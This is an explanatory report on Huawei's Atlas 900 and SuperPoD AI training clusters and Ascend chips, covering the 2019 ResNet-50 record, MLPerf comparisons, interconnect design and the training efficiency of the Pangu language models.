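# Huawei's Atlas 900 AI clusters and the training of large models on Ascend chips in China

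## The Atlas 900 of 2019 and its 59.8-second training record

The Atlas 900 is a line of computers that the Chinese technology company Huawei builds for training neural networks. Huawei announced the first one in Shanghai on 18 September 2019, four months after the United States had put the company on its Entity List of restricted buyers. The machine ran on the Ascend 910, a chip Huawei designed itself. Huawei called it the world's fastest AI training cluster because it had trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, in 59.8 seconds. That record no longer stands, and Huawei has since reused the Atlas 900 name for much larger systems.

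### What a training cluster has to do

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits a set of examples. Nearly all of the work is matrix multiplication, and an accelerator is a chip built for that arithmetic. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Huawei calls its accelerators neural processing units (NPUs). A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication. FLOPS, with a capital S, means floating-point operations per second. A TFLOPS is 10^12 operations per second, a PFLOPS is 10^15 and an EFLOPS is 10^18.

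Chip makers quote peak speeds, which a chip would reach only if its arithmetic units were busy in every cycle. The peak is higher in formats that use fewer bits per number, so a peak in FP16, which uses 16 bits, is not comparable with one in FP32, which uses 32. TechInsights, a semiconductor analysis firm, describes the Ascend 910 as having 32 "Da Vinci" cores, each with 4,096 units that perform one multiplication and one addition per cycle at 1 GHz. Its peak at FP16 is therefore 32 × 4,096 × 2 × 10^9 operations per second, or about 262 TFLOPS, which Huawei states as 256. The peak is twice as high with 8-bit integers.

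The Ascend 910 supplies those units with data from 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory packaged beside the processor, at 1,228 GB per second. At two bytes per number, the memory delivers roughly 600 billion numbers a second, while the chip can perform 262 trillion operations a second, so it must use each number about 400 times to run at full speed. Large matrix multiplications allow that much reuse, but simpler steps such as adding two arrays do not. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic, is always well below 100%.

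Adding chips raises the peak in proportion. Whether training speeds up depends on how the job divides, and there are three main ways to divide it:

- **By data.** Every chip holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of a batch of examples. It computes a gradient, which is the direction in which each parameter should move. All the chips then combine their gradients in an exchange called all-reduce, and each applies the same update.
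- **By layer.** Each chip holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next chip. This saves memory, but chips sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains.
- **Within a layer.** Several chips hold slices of the same matrix and swap partial results at every layer, which requires very fast links.

ResNet-50 has only about 25 million parameters, so it fits easily on one chip and the record attempts needed only the first method.

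### The machine

Each Atlas 900 server holds eight Ascend 910s and four of Huawei's Kunpeng 920 general-purpose processors. HCCS, Huawei's proprietary link, joins the accelerators in fully connected groups of four, with three ports per chip at 30 GB per second each. Standard PCIe 4.0 links connect each accelerator to the rest of its server. Each accelerator also has a 100-gigabit Ethernet link to other servers, running RoCE, a protocol that lets one machine write directly into another's memory without involving the processors in between.

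Huawei's account of the engineering focuses mostly on that last network. All-reduce is a synchronised step, so no chip can start on the next batch until the slowest transfer has finished. A single lost packet, which the sender must detect and resend, can therefore keep a thousand chips waiting. Huawei's *The Technologies Behind the World's Fastest AI Cluster* (2020) reports that losing one packet in a thousand halves network throughput, and that at 2% loss the network breaks down. To prevent such losses, Huawei used "lossless" Ethernet, in which the switches run an algorithm that predicts congestion and reschedules traffic before their buffers overflow.

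ResNet-50's gradients take up about 50 MB at FP16. A common form of all-reduce moves about twice that through each chip, which takes roughly 8 milliseconds at 100 gigabits per second. A one-minute run with around 1,400 updates allows about 42 milliseconds for each, and if network throughput halves, communication takes 16 of them. Programmers can hide part of the communication time by sending the gradients of some layers while the chip is still computing others, but there is little time to spare.

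Reports of the launch gave different sizes for the machine, but both fit the product, at different ends of its range. Huawei (2019) wrote of "thousands" of Ascend processors, while Zhao (2019), writing for the Chinese news outlet Caixin in *Huawei Launches 'World's Fastest AI Training Cluster'*, reported around 1,000. Huawei's product page, *Atlas 900 Computing Cluster (model 9000)*, lists 256 to 1,024 PFLOPS at FP16. At 256 TFLOPS per chip, that is 1,000 to 4,000 chips. The exact counts are probably 1,024 and 4,096, with Huawei counting 1,024 TFLOPS to the PFLOPS; TechInsights also gives 4,096 as the maximum.

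Huawei set the 59.8-second record with a cluster at the small end of the Atlas 900's size range. *Atlas AI Computing Platform*, a set of Huawei course slides from 2020, lists 1,024 Ascend 910s for the run. This is consistent with Huawei's figure for the network, since 100 terabits per second serves 1,000 chips at 100 gigabits per second each. Anyone who took the press release to mean that thousands of chips had set the record would have overestimated the number by a factor of up to four.

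### How the record compares with the one before it

The task was to train ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k, about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, until the network correctly classified 75.9% of separate test images. That threshold comes from MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which entrants train the same models to the same accuracy under common rules.

The earlier record belonged to the Japanese company Fujitsu. *Extremely Accelerated Deep Learning* (Tabuchi, Kasagi and colleagues, 2019) reported a time of 70.4 seconds under MLPerf's version 0.6 rules. Huawei's slides show two unnamed vendors at 70.2 and 76.8 seconds. These are almost certainly Fujitsu and Google, whose MLPerf times of 1.17 and 1.28 minutes convert to exactly those values. Yicai Global put the old record at 69.8 seconds, a figure that seems to come from adding Huawei's "10 seconds faster" to 59.8.

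Each peak in the table below is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed per chip, which is about 125 TFLOPS for Nvidia's V100, 256 for the Ascend 910, and 105 for Google's TPU v3. The TPU figure is calculated from Synced (2020), which gives over 430 PFLOPS for a machine with 4,096 TPU v3 chips.

| Run | Chips | Peak, 16-bit | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,536 V100 | 192 PFLOPS | 79.8 s | 76.97% |
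| Google | 1,024 TPU v3 | 108 PFLOPS | 76.8 s | 76.28% |
| Fujitsu | 2,048 V100 | 256 PFLOPS | 70.4 s | 76.10% |
| Huawei | 1,024 Ascend 910 | 262 PFLOPS | 59.8 s | 75.9% |

Huawei used half as many chips as Fujitsu, but each had twice the peak speed, so the two machines had the same nominal peak. Huawei's finished in 15% less time. Google's result is in some ways more impressive, since its machine had well under half the nominal peak of Huawei's and took only 28% longer. All four runs met the 75.9% target, though Huawei's did so only narrowly. Such records reflect the network and software as well as the chips. Fujitsu and Nvidia used the MXNet framework, Google used TensorFlow, and Huawei used its own MindSpore, which according to TechInsights ran all of the company's tests.

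The bigger doubt is how Huawei timed the run. MLPerf's version 0.5 rules counted the time a system needs to initialise itself, and version 0.6 dropped it. *Yet Another Accelerated SGD* (Yamazaki, Kasagi and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier Fujitsu run of 74.7 seconds under the old rules and prints the log, in which six seconds pass before training begins. Six seconds is more than half of Huawei's lead. Huawei's slides give the model, dataset, chip count and accuracy of its run, but neither the timing rule nor the number of passes over the data, so the only support for the 59.8-second figure is Huawei's own claim.

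### How much of the machine the run used

One pass of an image through ResNet-50 takes about 8 billion FLOP, and computing the gradients takes roughly twice as much again, for about 25 billion per training image. *Characterizing Deep Learning Training Workloads on Alibaba-PAI* (2019) offers a cross-check: its 1.56 trillion FLOP per training step comes to 24 billion per image if each step covered 64 images. Assume 90 passes over the dataset, the length of Fujitsu's 74.7-second run and of the runs in *ImageNet Training in Minutes* (2017). Then:

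25 × 10^9 FLOP × 1.28 × 10^6 images × 90 passes ≈ 2.9 × 10^18 FLOP

Over 59.8 seconds that is 48 PFLOPS, or 18% of the peak of 1,024 chips. (Huawei's 2020 article puts ImageNet training at "ten billion" operations, which would not cover a single image. This may be a translation slip, since Chinese counts in units of 10^8 and losing one such unit would turn 10^18 into ten billion.)

The number of passes is the least certain part of this estimate, because good tuning can reach the target sooner. In *Scalable Second Order Optimization for Deep Learning* (2020), ordinary optimisers needed 2,512 steps to reach 75.9%, which is about 64 passes if each step covered 32,768 images. *MKOR* (2023) reached it in 57 passes with a more elaborate optimiser, compared with 88 for the ordinary one. The Atlas 900's utilisation falls to 13% at 64 passes and 12% at 57.

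Huawei's other figures suggest that the run made fewer than 90 passes. Ninety passes in 59.8 seconds would require each chip to process 1,881 images per second, but the course slides give 1,802 for a single chip working alone. Huawei's *Atlas 900 AI Cluster*, another product page, claims that the cluster keeps "over 80%" of ideal speed as it grows. At 80%, 1,024 chips would complete about 69 passes in 59.8 seconds, for a utilisation of 14%. This estimate is uncertain because MindSpore's *Benchmarks* later recorded 2,115 images per second on one chip, and at that rate 90 passes would have been feasible. A utilisation between 12% and 18% seems likely.

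Most of the cluster's unused computing capacity was lost inside the chips, not in the network. A single Ascend 910 processing 1,802 images per second does 45 TFLOPS of useful arithmetic, only 18% of its peak, even with no other server involved. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the first Ascend 910's vector unit, which handles the simpler operations between matrix multiplications, may have been too slow to keep the matrix unit supplied, and that limited on-chip memory also slowed the chip. Fujitsu had similar utilization in its 74.7-second run, which processed 1.73 million images per second, about 17% of the peak of its 2,048 V100s. ResNet-50 consists of many small layers, which hardware of that period ran inefficiently.

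### The MLPerf results and what came after

The closest thing to an outside check came on 29 July 2020, when MLPerf published its version 0.7 training results. MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, says that closed-division entrants all use the same model and optimiser, while the open division allows more variation. ServeTheHome's *MLPerf 0.7 Training Results When Winners Only Apply* lists closed-division results for 512 Ascend 910s in two categories, one for cloud systems and one for systems in research or internal use. Huawei also had four of the five open-division results. All of its entries were for ResNet-50, one of the suite's eight tests.

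TechInsights reported that the 512-chip cluster was 32% faster than a similar cluster of V100s and reached about 90% of the score of Nvidia's newer A100 at the same size. ServeTheHome made a less favourable comparison with a V100 entry, in which Huawei used 64 times as many chips for about 56 times the performance. But that entry had only eight GPUs, and small systems lose less performance to communication, so the comparison at equal size is a better guide to the chip. These results make the 59.8-second time more believable but don't confirm it, because the MLPerf cluster was half the size. A year later a second organisation entered the chip. AIwire's *Latest MLPerf Results See Intel, Graphcore, Google Increase Their Presence Behind Nvidia* (2021) mentions an entry from Peng Cheng Laboratory in China with 64 Ascend 910s. The laboratory was a close partner of Huawei's and had built its own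 supercomputer mainly from the Atlas 900, so it was not an impartial tester.

NVIDIA beat the 59.8-second record in the same July 2020 round, training ResNet-50 in 0.76 minutes, or 46 seconds. In 2022, Google trained it in 0.191 minutes, about 11 seconds, with 4,096 of its TPU v4 chips, as AIwire (2022) reported.

Even in 2019, little could be inferred from the record about training language models, which have since become the main use of such clusters. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025) lists tests in MLPerf's current suite based on Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The larger model has about 16,000 times as many parameters as ResNet-50. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). The computation in Huawei's record run would therefore have been enough to train the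 405-billion-parameter model on about 1.2 million tokens, roughly the text of ten novels, whereas such models train on trillions of tokens.

Large language models also need far more memory than ResNet-50. Training commonly takes around 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimiser state. That is 0.4 GB for ResNet-50, 128 GB for the smaller Llama model and about 6,500 GB for the larger, while an Ascend 910 has 32 GB. Models of that size have to be split by layer or within layers, so chips must exchange data in the middle of the computation, which they did not do in the 2019 run. Training them also takes weeks, so the software has to recover when chips fail, which a one-minute run cannot test. The Ascend 910 was first publicly used for training on this scale in 2021, with PanGu-α, the first very large language model trained on it.

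## From the Atlas 900 SuperCluster to the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, 2023 to 2026

Huawei enlarged the Atlas 900 in two ways. In 2023 it joined more servers through Ethernet switches, much as it had in 2019, and called the result a SuperCluster. In 2025 it joined hundreds of chips through its own, much faster link, so that software can treat them as one machine, and called that a SuperPoD. Its largest current systems connect many SuperPoDs through Ethernet or Huawei's own network.

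### The SuperCluster of 2023

Huawei (2023) launched the Atlas 900 SuperCluster in Shanghai on 20 September 2023 to train very large language models. Servers with eight Ascend chips each connect to a lower layer of switches, and an upper layer connects those switches. The design supports up to 2,250 servers, or 18,000 chips, more than four times the maximum of the 2019 machine.

The number of ports on each switch limits how many chips a two-layer network can connect. If every switch has k ports and each lower switch connects half of them to the upper layer, the network can serve k²/2 chips at full speed, so 18,000 chips need about 190 ports per switch. Huawei built the SuperCluster around a new switch, the XH16800, with densely packed 800-gigabit ports.

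Huawei also claimed that the cluster could train continuously for a month or more, compared with several days for earlier clusters. A cluster this large can't run for a month without failures. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) notes that Meta's training of Llama 3.1 on about 16,000 chips stopped 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. A month-long run therefore depends on how quickly the system can replace a failed part and resume from a saved copy of the model.

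It is unclear whether anyone built a SuperCluster at full size. Huawei's launch announcement gives no chip count and names no customer or site, so the figure of 18,000 chips is best read as a design limit.

### Inside the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD

The second approach reached customers in March 2025 with the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, put its maximum at 384 Ascend 910C chips and 300 PFLOPS. Xu said Huawei has no access to the most advanced chip manufacturing, so it tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. UnifiedBus, a protocol Huawei began researching in 2019, connects the chips.

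Dividing 300 PFLOPS by 384 chips gives about 780 TFLOPS per chip. Heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* identifies the format as BF16, another 16-bit format. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei's own engineers, allows a rough check. It reports a chip's throughput as both 6,688 tokens per second and 4.45 tokens per second for each TFLOPS of peak speed, which implies a peak of about 1,500 TFLOPS with 8-bit integers. If 16-bit arithmetic runs at half that speed, as it did on the 2019 chip, the peak is 750 TFLOPS per chip and 289 PFLOPS for the whole machine, so the 300 PFLOPS figure appears to be rounded up slightly.

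CloudMatrix384 is the service that Huawei Cloud runs on the A3, and the same paper describes the hardware in detail. The 910C (called the Ascend 910 in the paper) has two identical dies, or pieces of silicon, in one package. Each die has 24 cores for matrix arithmetic and 48 for simpler vector operations, and the two share eight stacks of memory. The chip's peak speed is about three times that of the 2019 Ascend 910, but each die is only about 1.5 times as fast.

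A full machine has 48 servers, each with eight NPUs and four Kunpeng processors, in 12 racks. Another four racks hold switches. UnifiedBus connects everything through two tiers of them:

- **Inside each server** are seven switch chips. Each belongs to a separate sub-network and has 16 links leading out of the server.
- **In the switch racks**, each of the seven sub-networks has 16 larger switch chips with 48 ports, one port for each server.

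A message between servers passes through a switch in the sender's server, an upper-tier switch in the switch racks and a switch in the receiver's server. Every upper-tier port is in use, so this layout cannot grow past 48 servers without bigger switches or a third tier, which is why the system has 384 chips.

Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers is within 3% of bandwidth inside a server, and that communication between servers adds less than a microsecond of delay. In the 2019 machine, a chip's links within its group of four were about seven times as fast as its link to other servers.

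The A3 has two networks besides UnifiedBus. One links the NPUs of different SuperPoDs using RDMA over Ethernet (RoCE), as in 2019. The other connects the general-purpose processors to storage, management software and the rest of the data centre. Keeping these two networks separate keeps slow storage traffic away from traffic between the NPUs, though Huawei hopes to merge them eventually.

UnifiedBus also lets a processor directly address memory in another server. *一文看懂昇腾超节点* (陈, 2026) reports that an industry white paper of July 2026 requires this ability in its definition of a SuperPoD, so a group of servers connected by a fast network does not qualify without it.

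### How a token moves through a mixture of experts

This bandwidth is most useful for a model design called a mixture of experts, which replaces some of a model's large layers with many smaller sub-networks, the experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token. In each of its 58 mixture-of-experts layers, a small network called a router picks eight of 256 experts. The design cuts arithmetic by a factor of about 18 but doesn't cut memory, because the router may pick any expert for the next token. The experts therefore have to be spread over many chips.

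Suppose one chip is processing the word "cluster" in a sentence. It stores the word as a list of 7,168 numbers, about 14 KB at 16 bits each. In each layer:

1. The chip runs the attention step, which brings in information from earlier words.
2. The router scores all 256 experts and picks eight, which may be on eight different chips.
3. The first chip sends the 14 KB list to each of them.
4. Each expert does its matrix multiplications and sends back a list of the same length.
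5. The first chip adds up the eight results, weighted by the router's scores.

The word can enter the next layer only after this step, and the router there makes a new choice. In training, gradients later travel back along the same routes.

Each chip also hosts experts that serve other chips' tokens, so for every token it processes, it sends about 16 lists per layer on average, eight with copies of its own token and eight with results for others. Over 58 layers that comes to 13 MB. The token's forward pass takes about 74 billion FLOP, which a 910C could do in 95 microseconds at peak speed. Sending 13 MB takes about 270 microseconds over a 400-gigabit link, the kind that joins servers in DeepSeek's own Nvidia clusters, so the chip would spend most of its time waiting.

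UnifiedBus is about eight times faster. Xu put the newer Ascend 950's interconnect bandwidth at 2 TB per second, 2.5 times that of the 910C, which puts the 910C at 800 GB per second. If that counts both directions, as such figures usually do, the chip can send 400 GB per second and the 13 MB takes 33 microseconds. Software can hide that delay by running the transfer during the arithmetic. Programmers can also reduce the traffic by sending numbers in 8 bits or limiting how many servers each token can be sent to.

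陈 reports that Huawei's own simulations suggest communication can take more than 40% of training time in a cluster of 100,000 chips, with utilisation often below 30%. Huawei sells a solution to this problem, so its estimate deserves some caution, but the calculation above makes it plausible. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 rather than training it, so their experiments don't settle whether the estimate is right. In those experiments, a chip generated 1,943 tokens per second with a single expert on each die.

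### The cost compared with an Nvidia rack

The A3's closest contemporary was Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 GPUs. Heise lists the rack at 180 PFLOPS at BF16, or 2,500 TFLOPS per GPU, so a 910C is about 31% as fast as one Nvidia GPU. The A3 has 5.3 times as many chips as the Nvidia rack and is 1.7 times as fast.

The main drawback is power consumption. Heise puts the draw of a CloudMatrix384 at around 560 kilowatts. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, which draws on the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, reports about four times the power draw of the Nvidia rack and 2.3 times less performance per watt. The subtitle of the original analysis, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), gives the latter figure as 2.6. Four times the power for 1.7 times the speed works out at 2.4 times less performance per watt,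 so 2.3 fits the other figures better.

The A3's other drawback is that it needs many optical parts. Xu says copper cables can carry fast signals between two cabinets at most, and the A3's chips fill 12. Nvidia can use copper because all 72 of its GPUs sit in one rack. Huawei needs transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. Tom's Hardware counts 6,912 of them, or 18 per chip. Patel and colleagues give a figure of 14 per chip, which would make 5,376. The other 1,536 probably serve the network between SuperPoDs.

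The extra chips also give Huawei's system more memory. TrendForce reports that it has over 3.6 times the memory capacity of the Nvidia rack and 2.1 times the total memory bandwidth, even though it uses an older generation of memory. This is an advantage for mixture-of-experts models, which need a lot of memory relative to their computation.

### The Atlas 950 SuperPoD

Xu announced the successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, in September 2025. It would have up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 128 cabinets, with 32 more cabinets for communications, and occupy 1,000 square metres. Each chip would deliver 1 PFLOPS in FP8, an 8-bit format, for a total of about 8 EFLOPS. Huawei planned to release the system in the fourth quarter of 2026.

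The Ascend 950 improves on the 910C mostly through faster links, support for FP8 and FP4 (a 4-bit format), and 144 GB of memory that delivers 4 TB per second. It is not clearly a faster chip. If it runs half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, as is usual, it manages about 500 TFLOPS against the 910C's 780. Huawei's Xu expected the full Atlas 950 to train 17 times as fast as the A3 with 21 times as many chips, so each new chip would contribute about 20% less than each old one. Some of that loss may come from coordinating a larger machine.

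Xu also compared the planned machine with Nvidia's NVL144, a rack that Nvidia had scheduled for the second half of 2026. The Atlas 950 would have 56.8 times as many chips and 6.7 times the computing power. Dividing one by the other gives:

6.7 ÷ 56.8 ≈ 0.12

Each Ascend chip therefore has about 12% of the speed of each Nvidia unit in the comparison. Those units are dies, and Nvidia packages two of them together. This is why the system also goes by the name NVL72, which Yicai's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* uses for the same Vera Rubin generation. Measured against a whole Nvidia package, an Ascend 950 has about 6% of the speed. The 910C had 31% of the speed of the Nvidia package it competed with, so by this measure Huawei fell much further behind in a single generation. (The earlier ratio is at BF16 and the later one at FP8, but that explains little of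 the change.)

Huawei has so far delivered a machine an eighth of the planned size. The system it exhibited at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 had 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets, against a stated maximum of 8,192 chips, according to 凤凰网科技's *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026). Each cabinet holds 64 NPUs and 16 general-purpose processors. Links within a cabinet are electrical, and those between cabinets are optical.

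In September Huawei said that Ascend 950 SuperPoDs had entered commercial use (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). The commercial cloud version also has 1,024 chips and delivers 1 EFLOPS at FP8, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Customers in China could use it from 30 September and customers abroad from 30 November. Huawei says the service can sustain a training run for 40 days and recover from a failure within ten minutes (TechNode, *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets*, 2026), but no outside test of either claim has appeared.

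The strongest sign that 1,024 chips is the practical maximum comes from China's state news agency, Xinhua. According to its report *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), the maximum per SuperPoD rose from 1,024 chips in the 950 generation to 4,096 in the 960. The largest Ascend SuperPoD known to be in customers' hands therefore has 1,024 chips. By Huawei's own ratio, it has about 84% of the FP8 speed of one NVL144 rack, whereas the full version would have had 6.7 times the rack's speed.

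### The Ascend 960 and the 500,000-chip SuperCluster

Reports of the next system's chip count differ by almost a factor of four because they mix up two machines with nearly the same name. Xu's 2025 plan included an Atlas 960 SuperPoD with 15,488 chips in 220 cabinets, due in the fourth quarter of 2027. In September 2026 Huawei (2026) launched the Atlas 960E SuperPoD, which has at most 4,096 chips. The Chinese version of the announcement, in DoNews' *华为发布全球首个采用NPO的超节点*, leaves out the "E" and calls it the Ascend 960 SuperPoD. Jin (2026), in *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD*, reported the launch with the older plan's figures of 15,488 chips and 220 cabinets.

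The 960E delivers 2 PFLOPS per chip at FP8, so it reaches the 8 EFLOPS once planned for the Atlas 950 while using half as many chips. It also uses a new kind of optical part that converts signals to light within a few centimetres of the chip. Huawei says 5,500 of these replace 48,000 ordinary optical modules and save over 550 kilowatts, about as much as an A3 consumes. TechNode's launch report lists 40,000 modules, but 48,000 fits better because 5,500 parts at 7.2 terabits per second carry about as much as 48,000 modules at 0.8.

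| SuperPoD | Maximum chips | Peak speed | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 900 A3 | 384 | 0.3 EFLOPS (BF16) | In use since 2025 |
| Atlas 950, original plan | 8,192 | 8 EFLOPS (FP8) | No known delivery |
| Atlas 950, commercial version | 1,024 | 1 EFLOPS (FP8) | In use |
| Atlas 960E | 4,096 | 8 EFLOPS (FP8) | Launched, chips due in 2027 |
| Atlas 960, original plan | 15,488 | 30 EFLOPS (FP8) | Planned for late 2027 |

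Huawei has brought the 960 chip forward from the fourth quarter of 2027, the date on Xu's roadmap. It now expects one version, the 960DT, in the first quarter of that year and another, the 960PR, in the third. The 970, with a planned 4 PFLOPS at FP8, was to follow in late 2028.

The most ambitious item in the 2025 plan was the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, which would join 64 full-size SuperPoDs, or 524,288 chips, for 524 EFLOPS at FP8. It was due to go on sale in the fourth quarter of 2026. There is no sign that anyone has built one. The July report in 凤凰网科技 ranks it among the world's most powerful clusters but says only that it "can be extended" to 500,000 chips. A cluster of the planned size would take 512 SuperPoDs of the size now on sale. Huawei's September 2026 figures for 960E clusters, 512,000 and one million chips, are likewise sizes the network could support.

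A report on a rival's machine makes a hidden installation even less likely. *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (Wang and Ma, 2026), written in October 2026, describes the Sugon 8000, from the Chinese computer maker Sugon, as the country's first AI supercluster able to support over 100,000 domestic chips. An Ascend cluster five times that size would have been hard for Chinese state media to overlook.

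## Pangu and other large models trained on Ascend chips

Pangu is Huawei's family of language models, and its technical reports are the most detailed record of training on Ascend clusters. Four of them describe large runs: *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021), *PanGu-Σ* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2023), *Pangu Ultra* (2025) and *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). For the two mixture-of-experts models, the table also lists the active parameters, which are those used for any one token. The computation column assumes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

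| Model | Parameters | Ascend chips | Training tokens | Computation | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | 207 billion | 2,048, later 1,024 | 409 billion (calculated) | 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Unknown |
| PanGu-Σ | 1,085 billion (13 billion active) | 512 | 329 billion | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | 4% (calculated) |
| Pangu Ultra | 135 billion | 8,192 | 13.2 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 52% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 718 billion (39 billion active) | About 6,000 | Unknown | Unknown | 30% |

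All four reports identify the chips but not the product, so none is direct evidence about an Atlas 900. The hardware layouts give some indication of which systems were used. PanGu-α used 2,048 Ascend 910 chips, which is within the size range of the 2019 machine. Pangu Ultra ran on eight-chip servers connected by 200-gigabit Ethernet, which matches the design of the 2023 SuperCluster at a little under half its maximum size.

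### Checking the first three runs

Zeng and colleagues trained PanGu-α for 130,000 steps with 2,048 sequences per step. They then moved half the chips to other experiments and trained for another 130,000 steps with 1,024 sequences. Each sequence had 1,024 tokens:

130,000 × (2,048 + 1,024) × 1,024 ≈ 409 billion tokens

The team used the same formula (steps × batch × length) for the horizontal axis of its training curves. Multiplying the size of each source in its data list by the number of times the model went through it gives a lower total, about 318 billion tokens. But the list is inconsistent, because it puts public datasets at 10% of the training mix while its pass counts imply 30%, so the figure of 409 billion is probably better. Either way, the model was trained on at most about two tokens per parameter, compared with 98 for Pangu Ultra. Zeng and colleagues called their model under-trained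 because its error was still falling when they stopped.

PanGu-Σ has the most parameters of the four, but training it took about a twentieth of the computation used for PanGu-α. Ren and colleagues started from a 13-billion-parameter version of PanGu-α and replaced part of each of its top eight layers with 640 experts, which began as copies of the original part. Each token uses one expert per layer. Memory was the main difficulty, because a trillion-parameter model needs about 16 TB for weights, gradients and optimiser state, which is all that 512 chips with 32 GB each can hold. The team therefore kept the optimiser state in the servers' ordinary memory and updated only the experts that a step had used. This made training 6.3 times as fast as moving everything between that memory and the chips.

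The resulting speed was 69,905 tokens per second, which doesn't fit the rest of the report:

69,905 × 86,400 seconds × 100 days ≈ 604 billion tokens

PanGu-Σ showed that a small Ascend cluster could hold a trillion parameters, but it did not show that the cluster could train them efficiently. The training run covered 329 billion tokens in about 100 days, an average of 54% of the quoted speed. Interruptions may explain part of the gap. One saved copy of the model took up 10 TB, and uploading everything at once saturated the network and made training fail, so Ren and colleagues had to stagger the uploads. Even at the quoted speed, the chips did 5.5 PFLOPS of useful arithmetic, about 4% of their combined peak.

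Pangu Ultra is a dense model, meaning that every parameter works on every token, and its numbers hold together much better. Its computation comes to:

6 × 135 × 10^9 parameters × 13.2 × 10^12 tokens ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Huawei's Pangu team says its model took about 29% of the compute Meta used to train the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which puts the Pangu model at about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

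*Pangu Ultra* reports that chips sat idle in the pipeline for 6.8% of the time, which also matches the training setup. The team split the model's layers into eight pipeline stages. With p stages and n small batches passing through, the idle share is (p − 1) / (p − 1 + n). The cluster held 128 copies of the model, so a batch of 2,048 sequences gave each copy 16. With n = 16, the idle share was 7/23, or 30%. The team then gave each chip six separate groups of layers instead of one continuous block, so each turn in the pipeline took a sixth as long. This cut the idle share to 7/(7 + 96), or 6.8%.

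After this change, utilisation was about 43%. Further work, such as merging matrix multiplications with the communication that follows them, raised it to 52%. The report calls this a 9% relative gain, but it is a gain of nine percentage points, or 21% in relative terms. If each chip was about as fast as one die of the later 910C, the run took around 75 days. Nobody outside Huawei has confirmed the run, but the report's many details are consistent with each other, which would be unlikely if the account were invented.

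### How Pangu Ultra MoE rose from 18.9% to 30.0%

A mixture-of-experts model is harder to train efficiently than a dense model because it requires more communication between chips. Huawei's first attempt at training Pangu Ultra MoE used 18.9% of the peak computing power of about 4,000 Ascend chips.

The team had already chosen the model's architecture to suit the hardware. It simulated about 10,000 configurations on the Ascend 910B, the generation between the 910 and the 910C, and picked one with 61 layers and 256 experts per layer. In the simulation, this model trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with 66 layers. Its dimensions are multiples of 256, so they divide evenly into the 16 × 16 blocks that the chip's matrix unit processes. The simulator slightly underestimated the time for a training step, predicting 15.5 seconds when the actual time was 17.2.

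The rise to 30.0% came from changes to the software. *Pangu Ultra MoE* lists cumulative gains relative to the baseline, which convert to these levels:

| Change | Utilisation after it |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9% |
| Saving memory more selectively | 21.9% |
| Overlapping communication with arithmetic | 24.3% |
| Removing delays in the host processors | 28.2% |
| Fusing small operations | 30.0% |

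Training has to keep each layer's intermediate results in memory until the gradient calculation needs them. When memory runs short, the usual remedy is to discard a whole layer's results and recompute them later. The team recomputed only the results that needed little computation or took up the most space, and moved some others temporarily to the host's memory.

Each token goes to eight experts, so up to eight copies of it may cross the slow links between servers. The team spread each layer's experts over four servers and split the exchange into two stages. Chips in matching positions first gather one another's tokens, which sends three copies of each token between servers. Each server then keeps the tokens its own experts need and distributes them over its faster internal links. The chips process a different batch during the exchange, so 95% of the communication time overlapped with computation.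 A SuperPoD has less need for the two-stage exchange because its links between servers are nearly as fast as the links within each server.

Optimizing the work of the host processors produced the largest single gain, almost four percentage points. These general-purpose processors launch every operation on the accelerators, and when they fall behind, the accelerators sit idle. The team removed points at which processors had to wait for one another and tied training processes to fixed processor cores.

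**Fused operations.** Combining several small operations into one saves the time needed to launch each of them and to write intermediate results to memory.

The team also dealt with overloaded experts. Routers send more tokens to some experts than to others, and every chip then waits for the busiest one. Capping each expert's load would let the excess tokens skip it. At a cap of 1.5 times the average load, about 8% of tokens would have skipped their experts in the full-size model, and in smaller tests such a cap made the model worse. Huawei's software instead predicts the load from recent steps and moves experts between chips to even it out. The report attributes a relative gain of 10% to this method but doesn't list it in the step-by-step breakdown.

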